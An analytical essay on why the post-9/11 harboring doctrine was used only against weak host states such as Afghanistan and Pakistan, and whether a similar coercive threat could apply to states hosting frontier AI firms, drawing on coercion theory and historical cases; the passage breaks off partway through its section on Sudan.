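# Why the post-9/11 harboring doctrine was applied only to weak states, and whether it can transfer to states that host frontier AI firms

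## The harboring doctrine and the argument drawn from it

Under the harboring doctrine, the United States said it would treat states that harbored terrorists as it treated the terrorists themselves. President George W. Bush announced it on the evening of 11 September 2001, hours after al-Qaeda members flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Al-Qaeda was an Islamist network that trained recruits in Afghanistan, where it had its main camps, with the permission of the Taliban, the movement that ruled most of the country. Legal writers usually treat the doctrine as one part of a wider "Bush Doctrine", which also claimed a broad right to strike before an enemy does.

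The United States then made the threat to Afghanistan, Sudan and Pakistan. In principle, a government could make the same kind of threat to a state that hosts a company building dangerous artificial intelligence. One argument from the doctrine's history is that such a threat could never be applied to the states that host most of those companies.

### What Bush and his administration announced

On 11 September, Bush (2001) promised in *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks* to make "no distinction between the terrorists who committed these acts and those who harbor them". Taken literally, this covered only that day's attackers and whoever had sheltered them. The Pentagon's news service immediately read it more broadly, describing it in *Bush: No Distinction Between Attackers and Those Who Harbor Them* (Defense.gov, 2001) as a warning to countries that "turn a blind eye" to terrorists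 inside their borders. On that reading, the threat could apply to a government that gave a group no help beyond letting it stay in the country.

Nine days later, Bush (2001) turned the promise into a general rule in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*. The United States would from then on regard any nation that "continues to harbor or support terrorism" as "a hostile regime". The Los Angeles Times, in *Bush Vows Firm 'Justice,' Lists Demands to Taliban*, took the word "continues" as an amnesty in effect for governments such as Iraq and Syria, which had aided terrorists in the past and could still change course. The paper also noted that Bush aimed the campaign at groups "of global reach", which left out guerrillas who fight only in their own homelands. He made no exception for powerful hosts, since he put the choice to "every nation, in every region". He did not say what would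 happen to a "hostile regime", and the means he listed ranged from diplomacy and financial influence to weapons of war. Only the Taliban received an ultimatum with specific terms.

A year later the administration wrote the position into *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002). The chapter on terrorism, *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism*, makes no distinction between terrorists and those who "knowingly harbor or provide aid to" them. "Knowingly" narrows the threat by excluding governments unaware of a cell in one of their cities. "Provide aid" means that a state can be answerable for giving terrorists money or arms as well as shelter. In the same chapter, the White House wrote of "convincing or compelling states to accept their sovereign responsibilities" and offered help to governments that found the fight beyond their capacities.

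The administration's 2003 *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism* applied the doctrine by sorting states into four groups. The United States would work with the willing and able as partners, support the weak but willing, try to persuade the reluctant, and compel the unwilling. The strategy likens states that harbor terrorists to accomplices who shelter criminals, and holds them accountable for the actions of their "guests". It also names seven state sponsors of terrorism: Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, Cuba, North Korea and Sudan.

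No great power appears on that list. The threat's wording covered every state, but the 2002 strategy treated the powerful ones as helpers. In his covering letter, Bush placed the world's great powers "on the same side" against terrorism, called Russia a partner in the war on terror, and warned that weak states like Afghanistan could endanger American interests as much as strong states could.

How far the doctrine broke with existing law is disputed. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania liable for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, because Albania must have known of them. The court held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. But under the older rule, as summarized in *Harboring or Protecting* (Allen 2010), a victim could respond with force against the host only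 if the host had effective control of the armed group. The court set out that test in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. Nobody showed that the Taliban controlled al-Qaeda. *How the war against ISIS changed international law* (Scharf 2016) finds that al-Qaeda acted on its own in Afghanistan, but that the Taliban knowingly harbored it. It adds that no state objected to the new American policy during five days of debate at the UN General Assembly.

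Sadat, in *Terrorism and the Rule of Law*, gives that silence less weight. She argues that other governments accepted the Afghan war because of its particular facts, including that almost nobody recognised the regime and that the Security Council had already demanded the surrender of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. As a general rule, she argues, the doctrine could license incursions into any of the roughly sixty countries with reported al-Qaeda members. She adds that any other state could claim the same right, and that Russia and China, among others, might do so.

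### Why the threat went to the host

Al-Qaeda had little that the United States could threaten. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), Bush said that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". The 2002 strategy adds that such fighters seek martyrdom and that their "most potent protection is statelessness". The Taliban, by contrast, had an army and held a capital and most of a country, all of which they could lose. They also lived beside the camps and could close them if they chose. Pearlman and Atzili, two scholars of the Arab-Israeli conflict, write that governments commonly turn on the state that shelters a private group when they find it hard to fight the group directly.

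*Harboring* means letting a private group that harms other states live, train or operate on one's territory, whether by supporting the group or by tolerating it. The *host state* is the state where the private actor is based, and the *coercer* is the state that makes the threat. In the 1990s, for example, Bhutan harbored insurgents from India's northeast by tolerating them. The insurgents moved their bases to Bhutan and attacked India from there, and according to South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia*, the Bhutanese government ignored them because they posed no direct threat to Bhutan.

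*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* defines coercion as the use of threats and promises to make others do what they otherwise would not, largely by exploiting their vulnerabilities. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep a state from acting. Lieberman, in *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, gives its classical form as "if you do X, I will do Y", and the standard example is the Cold War threat of massive retaliation against a nuclear attack. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make a state act, or stop something it is already doing. For example, on 20 September Bush told the Taliban to deliver al-Qaeda's leaders, permanently close every training camp and let Americans inspect the sites. He said that if they did not hand over the terrorists, they would "share in their fate".

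The effect of the warning to nations that "continue" to harbor terrorists depended on whether a government already hosted them. For a government with none on its soil, the warning was a deterrent, and the government could satisfy Washington by doing nothing. A government already hosting a group had to visibly change its conduct under a foreign threat.

*Brute force* takes or destroys something without needing the other side to comply. American aircraft began bombing al-Qaeda's camps on 7 October 2001, and a bomb wrecks a camp whether or not the host agrees. The American letter to the Security Council that day, which Sadat reproduces, lists the Taliban's military installations alongside the camps, so the campaign also struck the host. Scharf makes a corresponding legal distinction between using force in a state and using it against that state. He writes that if a host only lets a group operate,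 the victim may strike the group but not the host's army or infrastructure. A strike within that limit may destroy the camps, but it puts little direct pressure on the host.

Pearlman and Atzili use *triadic coercion* to mean threatening or striking a host state so that it acts against a private group. Their definition, as English (2019) quotes it in *Triadic Coercion*, refers to military threats or strikes. They started from the 2006 war, when Israel bombarded Lebanon and demanded that it block attacks by Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement. They wondered why Israel would press a famously weak state to restrain a famously strong group, and in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to their book they conclude that such pressure was "bound to fail" wherever the host's regime was weak. Other writers use the term more loosely. South Asian Voices applies it to India's treatment of Bhutan, where India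 relied on diplomatic pressure and the possibility that it might act alone. The breadth of the definition affects how many cases can count for or against the argument that follows.

### The argument in four premises

A frontier AI firm is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Like an armed group, it is a private actor on a state's territory, and its models could harm people in other states. A foreign government that feared such harm might tell the host state to restrain the firm or be held responsible for the consequences, which would extend the harboring doctrine to AI firms. The argument that the doctrine does not extend to the main host states is as follows.

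1. The threat worked on Afghanistan, Sudan and Pakistan.
2. No great power has ever used it on another great power.
3. Great powers have not used it on one another because it depends on a host that cannot hit back.
4. Frontier AI firms sit mainly in the United States and China.

Conclusion: the doctrine cannot transfer to the United States or China, and can at most reach smaller hosts.

A *great power* here is a state that can retaliate with unacceptable harm to the coercer and relies on no other state for its protection. Premise 3 would be true by definition if it meant only that great powers can retaliate, so it must be read as a causal claim that fear of retaliation kept coercers from making the threat. The argument depends mostly on this claim, because premise 2 covers only what has happened so far, and the lack of a past case does not show that one cannot occur in the future.

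Whether Premise 1 is true depends on what "worked" means. In the strict sense, a threat worked only if it caused the host to act against the group. The premise then fails for any of the three countries if the government never acted, if it acted for its own reasons, or if the United States got what it wanted by brute force after the threat had failed. It is hard to tell in such cases why a government acted. Bhutan's army drove out the Indian insurgents in December 2003, and South Asian Voices credits Indian pressure, but by then the militants had also begun to endanger Bhutan's political stability.

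Premise 2 is false if one great power has ever threatened to punish another unless it dealt with a private group on its soil, even if the threat failed. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* treats American pressure on China over North Korea in 2017 as an example of coercion among three parties, but that case would not qualify, because North Korea is a state. A raid on a group inside a powerful host would qualify only if it came with a demand on the host. Allen recounts that in 1837 British soldiers from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned a ferry that Canadian rebels were using from American soil. That raid may not qualify, because it may not have come with such a demand and because the United States may not have been a great power at the time.

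Two kinds of evidence could undermine premise 3. The first is a case in which threats or strikes changed the behavior of a host that could retaliate. India and Pakistan are an obvious place to look, because both have nuclear weapons and in 2019 India tried to bomb a militant training camp at Balakot in Pakistan after a suicide attack in Kashmir. The second is a better explanation than fear of retaliation for why the doctrine was never applied to a great power. Perhaps no group sheltered by a great power ever did the United States harm on the scale of 11 September, or perhaps the great powers were cooperating, as the 2002 strategy claimed. If either explains the record, fear of retaliation may never have influenced the United States' decisions, and history does not support premise 3, even if the premise is true.

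Premise 4 is an empirical claim about where frontier firms are based, and it would fail if a substantial share of them were based outside the United States and China. It would also weaken if American and Chinese firms trained their models in data centres abroad, because a coercer could then choose whether to pressure the state where a company has its headquarters or the state where it has its data centres.

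The conclusion also rests on two assumptions that the numbered premises leave out. The first is that a firm resembles an armed group closely enough for the charge of harboring to make sense, even though the firm may be lawful, taxed and popular at home. The second is that a smaller host can be coerced without the danger of retaliation by a great power. The conclusion is qualified by "at most", so it does not claim that coercion would succeed against smaller hosts, and a small state may have a patron, a stronger state that protects it and might respond to an attack on it. If the patron is a great power, the coercer again faces the danger of retaliation, this time from a state it did not threaten.

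## What makes a host state weak

The argument's third premise is that the harboring doctrine requires a host too weak to retaliate. People also call a state weak when it depends on another state for money, arms, technology or protection, or when its government cannot control private groups on its territory. Each kind of weakness affects a threat differently, and a state can have one without the others.

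A host state can be weak because it cannot retaliate, depends on other countries economically, or lacks control over its own territory. Pakistan in 2001 had nuclear weapons, but it needed foreign money and had little control over the tribal areas along the Afghan border. Bhutan in 2003 could not have retaliated against India and relied heavily on India's economy, but its army drove Indian insurgents out of their camps in the country. *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon, 2014) points out that Basque separatists used France as a haven for years, even though France was weak in none of these ways.

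In American policy after 2001, "weak" usually meant lacking control. According to Arsenault and Bacon, definitions of a weak state typically include a government's "inability or refusal" to ensure security within its borders, which doesn't separate governments that can't from those that won't. They also report that other scholars think the weakest states make poor havens for terrorist groups, because foreigners stand out, local armed factions may attack them, and there are few banks or transport links to use. On this view, Pakistan and Kenya are more useful to a terrorist group than Afghanistan and Somalia.

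### When a threat is believable

A host has reason to believe a threat if the coercer would gain by carrying it out. A simple way to write this condition is:

B > A + r × L

B is the benefit the coercer expects from the attack, A is the loss it would take in carrying out the attack, r is the chance that the host retaliates, and L is the loss that retaliation would cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying out the threat brings a benefit of B = 100 and a loss of A = 20 before any retaliation, and that the probability of retaliation is r = 0.05. If the host can inflict a loss of 50, the expected loss is 20 + 0.05 × 50 = 22.5, well below the benefit, so the threat is easy to believe. It holds even if retaliation is certain, since 20 + 50 is still less than 100. If the host can inflict a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 20 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 520, more than five times the benefit.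 Against that host, the threat fails once r exceeds (100 − 20) / 10,000 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

So retaliation can deter a coercer even if the coercer thinks it unlikely. But the result also depends on B. If the private group could do enough harm to make B = 5,000, the coercer could credibly threaten the more dangerous host as long as r stayed below 49.8%. Whether fear of retaliation rules out a threat therefore depends on the stakes, and premise 3 is weaker for very large harms than for ordinary terrorism.

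The chance of retaliation also depends on what the coercer threatens to do. A host that would answer an air raid with missiles is unlikely to answer the loss of a loan that way. Suppose the coercer would lose 5 units by withholding aid, and there is a 0.1% chance that the host would retaliate and inflict a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is then 5 + 10 = 15, and the threat is believable if the coercer would gain more than 15 by withholding the aid. A state with nuclear weapons can therefore still be open to pressure if it needs money, because its weapons make attacking it more dangerous but do not replace the aid.

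A believable threat can still fail, because the host must also be able and willing to act. If it is able, its choice depends on what acting would cost and on how much punishment it would avoid. Let C be the cost to the host of acting against the group, D the damage from the coercer's punishment, p the chance of punishment if the host refuses, and q the chance of punishment even if it complies. The host gains by complying only if:

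C < (p − q) × D

With C = 100, D = 200 and p = 0.9, again in invented units, compliance saves the host 160 if q = 0.1. That is more than C, so the host does better to comply. If q = 0.6, compliance saves only 60, and the host does better to refuse.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, since nothing stops a powerful state from attacking a target that complies or making new demands of it. They conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. Their evidence is a survey experiment in which American citizens responded to a hypothetical dispute with China, so it is only suggestive of how governments would judge such promises.

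No level of punishment solves the problem if the host has no means of acting.

### Control over the group

The main evidence on control comes from Israel. *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, Triadic Coercion*, an interview about their book, describes a study of Israel's threats and strikes against every neighbor (Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority) from 1949 onward. Pearlman and Atzili researched how Israel's military and political leaders made decisions and how each host regime dealt with the armed groups on its soil. Because Israel is the coercer in every case, differences between the outcomes are more likely to come from the hosts, although Israel's own power also changed over seventy years. As a brief check, they also looked at India's conflict with Pakistan over Kashmiri separatists and at Turkey's conflicts with Iraq, Syria and Iran over the Kurdistan Workers'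 Party, an armed Kurdish movement.

They found that coercing a host state into acting against a group on its territory can succeed only if the host has a minimum of regime strength, meaning political cohesion and institutional capacity. A cohesive government can agree that avoiding the coercer's attacks is in the national interest. It then needs the competence to design measures against the group and enough authority at home to carry out an unpopular crackdown. If any of these is missing, the group stays, however much military power the coercer has.

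Egypt is Pearlman and Atzili's clearest example because it was first a weak host state and later a strong one. In the early 1950s, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, some of them to attack soldiers or civilians, and Israel struck Egyptian state targets in response. Neither King Farouk's monarchy nor the Free Officers, the soldiers who overthrew it, wanted these raids. But neither had the police or the authority in the Gaza Strip to stop them, and Israel's strikes achieved nothing. After the Suez War of 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser led a much stronger regime, and Egypt took measures along the border that Pearlman and Atzili say prevented attacks from its territory.

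Regime strength changed in 1956, but so did Egypt's incentives. Pearlman and Atzili write that the war also showed Nasser how strong Israel's army was and gave him more reason to avoid a fight he could not win. Egypt's compliance therefore fits both their theory and the simpler view that it had become more afraid. The earlier failures to stop the raids are better evidence for their theory, because both governments already wanted the raids to stop.

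In Syria, weakness affected what the regime wanted as well as what it could do. The Baath Party took power in 1963 after years of coups, and its rival factions competed by giving Palestinian guerrillas more support, access and freedom (Pearlman 2019, *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili's "Triadic Coercion"*). Israel responded to the guerrillas' attacks with heavy strikes and demanded that Syria "take responsibility" for the border. In Pearlman's account, the strikes failed because the divisions that had let the guerrillas in also kept the regime from restraining them. More generally, Pearlman and Atzili write in their *Preface and Acknowledgments* that Arab regimes' dealings with armed groups usually depended less on ideology than on the regimes' concern for their own survival.

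Lebanon resisted pressure for longer. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* counts Israel's attempts to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah in the 1990s as failures, and Israel tried again in the 2006 war. Lebanon's government could do little harm to Israel, but 165 Israelis died in that war, mostly because of Hezbollah. A coercer that considers only the host's army will therefore underestimate L, because the group may retaliate even if the host cannot.

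Bhutan is another case, not covered in the book. South Asian Voices doubts that Bhutan's army could have expelled the Indian insurgents in the 1990s. By 2003 Bhutan had strengthened its military and built the political resolve to fight. India trained and aided Bhutan's army instead of raiding the camps on its own, and so helped to create the capacity Bhutan needed to meet India's demand. From this case and one involving Pakistan in the 1980s, South Asian Voices concludes that regime strength "triumphs every time", but two cases are too few to support that conclusion. The reasoning can also become circular if analysts call a regime strong because it acted and weak because it did not, so studies of this kind are convincing only if they measure strength before the outcome.

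### Why coercers punish weak regimes anyway

If threats against weak regimes fail, it is puzzling that governments keep making them. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to strategic culture, meaning the beliefs, values and habits that make force against a host seem right whether or not it works. They find that Israel coerces host states far more than Turkey or India does, as the political scientist Shibley Telhami notes in his endorsement of their book.

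In their account of the 2006 war, Dan Halutz, the Israeli chief of staff, argued that Israel had to restore its deterrence after Hezbollah captured Israeli soldiers. Shimon Peres, then deputy prime minister, asked his colleagues to consider how the Arabs might respond and what Israel would do next. Halutz and the prime minister reportedly dismissed the question. Later, Halutz proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps, and a minister asked whether the government in Beirut could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly answered that this "is not my business".

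Pearlman and Atzili also found no sign that anyone had weighed the war's expected costs against its benefits. Hezbollah killed about four Israelis a year in the six years before the war, and at that rate it would have taken about forty years to reach the war's 165 Israeli deaths. Pearlman and Atzili concede that the earlier rate might not have continued. The comparison also leaves out any later attacks the war may have prevented, and preventing attacks was the benefit Israel's leaders said they wanted.

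Many Israelis also thought the strikes were justified regardless of what they achieved. Israel had withdrawn from Lebanon in 2000, and in their view Lebanon owed it a quiet border in return.

Culture may not be the whole explanation. The condition for a believable threat is easier to meet when the host cannot retaliate, because even a small benefit can then make an attack worthwhile. Leaders might benefit from weakening the group, satisfying voters or warning other states, even if they don't expect the host to comply. The evidence from 2006 suggests that Israel's commanders did not make this calculation either, but another government could make it and reach the same policy. Whether the policy comes from culture or calculation, the coercer's willingness to strike is poor evidence that the host can do what the coercer asks.

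### Will and capability

Pearlman and Atzili assess the strength of a whole regime, but Arsenault and Bacon argue that a government's will and capability differ from one resident group to another. They judge capability by what it would take to remove a particular group from a particular place. An army that can clear a foreign group from a border district may still be useless against a popular movement in the main cities, where the state would need prosecutors and judges. Arsenault and Bacon use will and capability to sort havens into three types, with examples from Pakistan as it stood in 2014.

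| Type of haven | Government's attitude to the group | Able to remove it? | Example in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | Supports it | Yes | The Afghan Taliban and their allies, the Haqqani Network |
| Enabled | Supports it | No | Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, which attacked Mumbai in 2008 |
| Contested | Opposes it | No | The Pakistani Taliban |

A government that opposes a group and can remove it should have no haven, so there is no fourth type.

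Lashkar-e-Tayyiba is a surprising case because its 200-acre headquarters was outside Lahore, in a part of Pakistan that the state governed comparatively well, and the army supported the group as a weapon against India. Arsenault and Bacon nevertheless judge that Pakistan could no longer easily get rid of it. The group had grown for a decade, recruited in the same districts as the army and included former officers, so attacking it might have split the army. They write that removing a haven takes much more effort than letting one form. A state that chooses to shelter a group can therefore become unable to expel it.

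This creates a practical problem for a coercer, because governments often disguise a lack of will as a lack of capacity. A coercer that misjudges the excuse either pays for training that the host will not use or punishes a government that cannot comply. It must also work out who controls the host's policy. Arsenault and Bacon say the army controlled Pakistan's policy on havens, so pressure on elected ministers might have reached the wrong people.

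They recommend different remedies for each type. For sponsored havens, they favor sanctions on the responsible officials and, if other options fail, limited strikes on the group. They credit prolonged international pressure with helping to change Libya's policy. For enabled havens, they would tie aid to visible steps such as prosecutions, so that will and capability grow together. For contested havens, the remedy may be to help the government or to work with local leaders who already oppose the group. A bare threat like the harboring doctrine's suits only sponsored havens, because only there is it enough for the host to change its mind.

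Regime strength is necessary for compliance but does not guarantee it. Arsenault and Bacon judge that the Pakistani army could have removed the Afghan Taliban but sheltered them to keep influence in Afghanistan and limit India's. When a government thinks a haven is necessary for its own security, they write, outsiders will find it very hard to change its policy.

### Why threats by stronger states often fail

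The harboring cases are too few to show whether a coercer's own strength helps, but a larger body of evidence covers threats between states on any subject. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats to terrorist groups and threats made during wars. A threat counts as a failure if the target refused and the challenger then took what it wanted by force.

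The targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. Greater strength went with less success:

| Challenger's position | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% (59 of 163) |
| Did not outspend the target | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 18.2% (6 of 33) |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 45.8% (81 of 177) |

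Sechser warns that these simple comparisons do not control for other differences between the cases. Strong states may make harsher demands or pick harder disputes. He also notes another study's finding that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. Most episodes involved territory, and he did not separately examine demands about private groups. Still, the figures are evidence against the assumption that an overwhelming advantage makes a threat work.

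Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses reputation to explain why a state may refuse a stronger challenger's demands. A state that gives in to a threat may look easy to threaten again. The challenger can make up for this by asking for less or by offering something in return. But he argues that military strength makes a challenger more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation. The challenger then offers too little, and the target refuses even though it is likely to lose a war.

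Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the Soviet Union's pressure on Finland in 1939. Joseph Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. Sechser recounts that Stalin thought the Finns would not dare to resist, and conceded little in months of talks. The threat failed. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. The Soviet Union won after more than three months of fighting and took more land than Stalin had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers.

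In the same chapter Sechser gives a second reason, which does not require the challenger to misjudge reputation. A more powerful challenger has less to fear from war, so it takes more risks with its demands. Suppose the target owns something worth 100, and the challenger has a 60% chance of winning it in a war. The most the target would give up to avoid war is either 70 or 90, and the challenger thinks the two equally likely. It can demand 70 and be sure of getting it, or demand 90 and face an even chance of war.

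If the challenger would suffer losses of 20 in a war, fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to it. Demanding 90 leads to war half the time, so that demand is worth half of 90 plus half of 40, or 65, and the challenger does better to demand 70. If its losses would be only 2, fighting is worth 58 and demanding 90 is worth 74, so it demands 90 and accepts the risk of war.

The same reasoning applies to a host that shelters a private group. If the host cannot hit back, the coercer can easily make a believable threat but has less reason to moderate its demands. Sechser concludes that, by contrast, a coercer asks for less when it expects firm resistance, and its threat is then more likely to succeed. A coercer might therefore make a modest demand of a powerful host, such as arresting particular people instead of dismantling a whole organization.

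The data also contain evidence against a strong reading of premise 3. In 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target, one major power threatened another, as the United States did the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962. Sechser counts eight leading states as major powers, some of them before nuclear weapons existed, so the term is broader than "great power" as defined here. Still, the Cuban case alone shows that the ability to retaliate does not always prevent a threat. Major powers threatened minor ones much more often, in 114 pairs.

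### A rival next door

A weak host also has other enemies to consider. *Deadly Triangles* (Allen, Bell and Clay 2018) uses two standard datasets of military disputes and international crises to examine why minor powers ever resist major ones. Their resistance is a puzzle, according to a 2012 conference version of the paper, because both sides should be able to foresee who would win and agree on terms without fighting. Earlier models treated the major and minor power as if they were alone. *Deadly Triangles* adds the minor power's neighboring rival and that rival's relationship with the major power, and finds that these affect how likely the minor power is to fight.

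Allen and colleagues' leading examples are Pakistan and Iraq after 11 September. They class Pakistan as less likely to resist American demands because of its regional rivalry, and Iraq as more likely because of its own. A plausible reading is that rivalry made refusing more dangerous for Pakistan, which feared the United States would side with India, but made complying more dangerous for Iraq, which feared looking weak to Iran. Iran was itself hostile to the United States and would not have welcomed an American victory on its border as a partner would.

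This makes dependence partly a matter of geography. A government may need a coercer's goodwill because of a rival neighbor, and stop needing it if the rivalry ends or another protector appears. The coercer's threat could therefore become much more or less effective even if its army and the host's regime stayed the same.

### The difficulty of finding a suitable host

The host states that are easiest to threaten are often the least able to comply, because they lack the tax revenue, competent officials and disciplined army that help a government both control groups at home and hurt an attacker. States that have these resources are better able to comply but harder to threaten.

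Coercion of this kind has the best chance against the exceptions, which are states that can control the groups they host but cannot expect to defeat the state coercing them. Egypt after 1956 could police Gaza but could not expect to beat Israel, and Bhutan in 2003 could clear the camps but could not fight India. Arsenault and Bacon put Afghanistan before 2001 among the states that had, to varying degrees, the capacity to end the havens they supported. On that account, the Taliban would have been able to act against the groups they hosted, despite being weak against the United States.

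A great power usually has the control that Pearlman and Atzili consider essential, so it could comply with a demand. But their evidence that strong regimes comply comes from hosts such as Nasser's Egypt, which had more to fear from a war than Israel did. This evidence does not show how a regime would respond if it were equally strong at home and could also retaliate with unacceptable harm. To make such a host comply, a coercer would need stakes high enough to justify the risk of retaliation, a way to exploit the host's dependence without attacking, or a demand small enough for the host to accept.

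## What the threat achieved in Afghanistan, Sudan and Pakistan

Three years before Bush announced the doctrine, the United States made much the same threat to Afghanistan and Sudan. In August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. It also formally warned both governments that it would hold them directly responsible for any attack on Americans by bin Laden's network as long as they gave the network sanctuary. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes this warning.

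The earlier warning makes premise 1 easier to test, because it shows how each government behaved under a similar threat before 11 September. Any change that came before the doctrine must have had another cause. The doctrine may have caused changes that came soon afterwards, but other pressures on these governments also increased that month.

### Afghanistan

American officials pressed the Taliban to expel bin Laden more than thirty times before the attacks of 2001, according to *The Taliban File* (2003), published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. They seem to have come closest in 1998. That summer Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, promised Prince Turki bin Faisal, the head of Saudi intelligence, that bin Laden would go. Two days after the American missile strikes, Omar told a State Department official that he was open to discussing bin Laden's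 presence. According to a 9/11 Commission investigator's testimony reported by UPI (2004), American intelligence learned that Taliban leaders argued that autumn over whether bin Laden could stay. But when Turki asked Omar in September to keep his promise, Omar refused. The two sides shouted at each other, and Saudi Arabia suspended diplomatic relations.

Sanctions did no better. In 1999 the United States effectively declared the Taliban a state sponsor of terrorism, and the UN Security Council imposed economic and travel sanctions, adding an arms embargo in December 2000. The 9/11 Commission found that these measures had no visible effect on Omar, who cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. At the end of 1999 the Taliban's ministers unanimously agreed to stand by bin Laden, and Omar executed at least one subordinate who opposed that policy.

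This looks more like a lack of will than a lack of control. Unlike the leaders of the weak regimes that Pearlman and Atzili studied, Omar could overrule his critics and kill them. He also had reasons to keep bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission notes that bin Laden brought the Taliban money and other benefits, and that Omar stood by him when other Taliban leaders objected.

Before September 2001, Omar could also expect little punishment for refusing. The missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, proposed repeated strikes, partly to persuade the Taliban to hand bin Laden over. Senior officials were unconvinced because they thought the camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles and feared that another miss would win bin Laden more recruits. In September 2000, the American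 ambassador to Pakistan assured a senior Taliban official that the United States "was not out to destroy the Taliban", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2005).

After 11 September the threat was much easier to believe. On 20 September Bush made his demands about al-Qaeda and also told the Taliban to free imprisoned foreigners and protect journalists, diplomats and aid workers. He ruled out negotiation.

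Omar had already heard the main terms in private from General Mahmud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI. Mahmud flew to Afghanistan on 17 September and told Omar to hand over bin Laden and thirteen associates and to close the camps. He reported that the Taliban's response was "not negative on all these points". A week later he told Wendy Chamberlin, the American ambassador in Islamabad, that Omar was frightened and that it would be better for Afghans to deal with bin Laden themselves. Chamberlin answered that Omar had met none of the American demands. Mahmud tried again on 28 September, but Omar agreed only to "think about" the proposals.

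These exchanges come from cables in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011). Mahmud may have exaggerated Omar's willingness to bargain, because the ISI had backed the Taliban for years and Pakistan stood to lose an ally if war broke out.

According to *Wartime*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on the weeks after the attacks, the State Department proposed giving the Taliban an ultimatum of 24 to 48 hours and assumed that they would not comply. Bush at first wanted to strike the Taliban, wait to see whether they got the message, and hit them hard if they had not. Bombing of that kind is still compellence, because the target can stop it by changing its policy.

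By 30 September, however, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was advising Bush to aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other states. On 7 October, the day the bombing began, Washington asked Pakistan to deliver a last message to Omar. In it, Washington urged him to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders for his own survival and warned that "every pillar of the Taliban regime will be destroyed".

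Omar may have thought that giving up bin Laden would do little to protect him, since he could doubt that the United States would attack him for refusing before September 2001, or that it would spare him for complying afterwards. This is conjecture, because the cables record what Omar's visitors heard, not his private reasons. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that he would not have surrendered a guest and ally whatever the consequences.

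Whatever his reasons, Omar refused, so the threat failed as compellence, and the United States used force to get what it had demanded. In its letter to the Security Council on 7 October, which Sadat quotes, the United States justified the war by citing the Taliban's refusal to change their policy.

The invasion was brute force because its success did not depend on what the Taliban decided. The war plan began with air strikes and raids, then moved to overthrowing the regime. The Northern Alliance, the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban, had about 40 tanks near Kabul in mid-October against the Taliban's 130, by an American intelligence estimate. Yet it took the city on 13 November, after weeks of American air strikes.

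A year after Bush's speeches, Hamid Karzai led a new government in Kabul, and al-Qaeda had lost its sanctuary. The 9/11 Commission reports that the campaign killed or captured about a quarter of al-Qaeda's known leaders, including its military commander, Mohammed Atef. Bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, escaped. Almost all of al-Qaeda's remaining forces took refuge in Pakistan's mountainous frontier provinces.

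If the Taliban had complied, they would have stayed in power and taken on the job of keeping al-Qaeda out. Removing them gave that job to the United States and the new Afghan government. The White House was reluctant to accept it, and its strategy paper of 16 October 2001 opposed any military commitment after the Taliban fell. By 2006, the American ambassador in Kabul, Ronald Neumann, was warning that spending too little on roads and the economy helped the Taliban. He reported that Taliban leaders were boasting that they could outlast the Americans.

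The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, almost twenty years after the invasion. In the Doha agreement of February 2020, the United States had promised to withdraw its troops, and the Taliban had promised to stop al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. On 31 July 2022, an American drone killed al-Zawahiri, by then al-Qaeda's leader, in Kabul, where he was living. The United States called his presence a breach of the agreement, while the Taliban said they had not known he was there. Either the Taliban were harboring al-Qaeda's leader again, or they were unable to keep him out of their capital.

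The invasion may still have achieved its main purpose, since al-Qaeda did not mount another attack on the scale of 11 September in those twenty years. But that would show that force worked, and premise 1 is about the threat of force.

### Sudan

Sudan made bin Laden leave five years before the doctrine existed. He had moved there in 1991 at the invitation of Hassan al-Turabi, whose Islamist party had recently come to power as part of a coalition. Bin Laden agreed to build roads and help the government fight separatists in the south. In return, Turabi let him use Sudan as a base for his businesses and for preparing for holy war.

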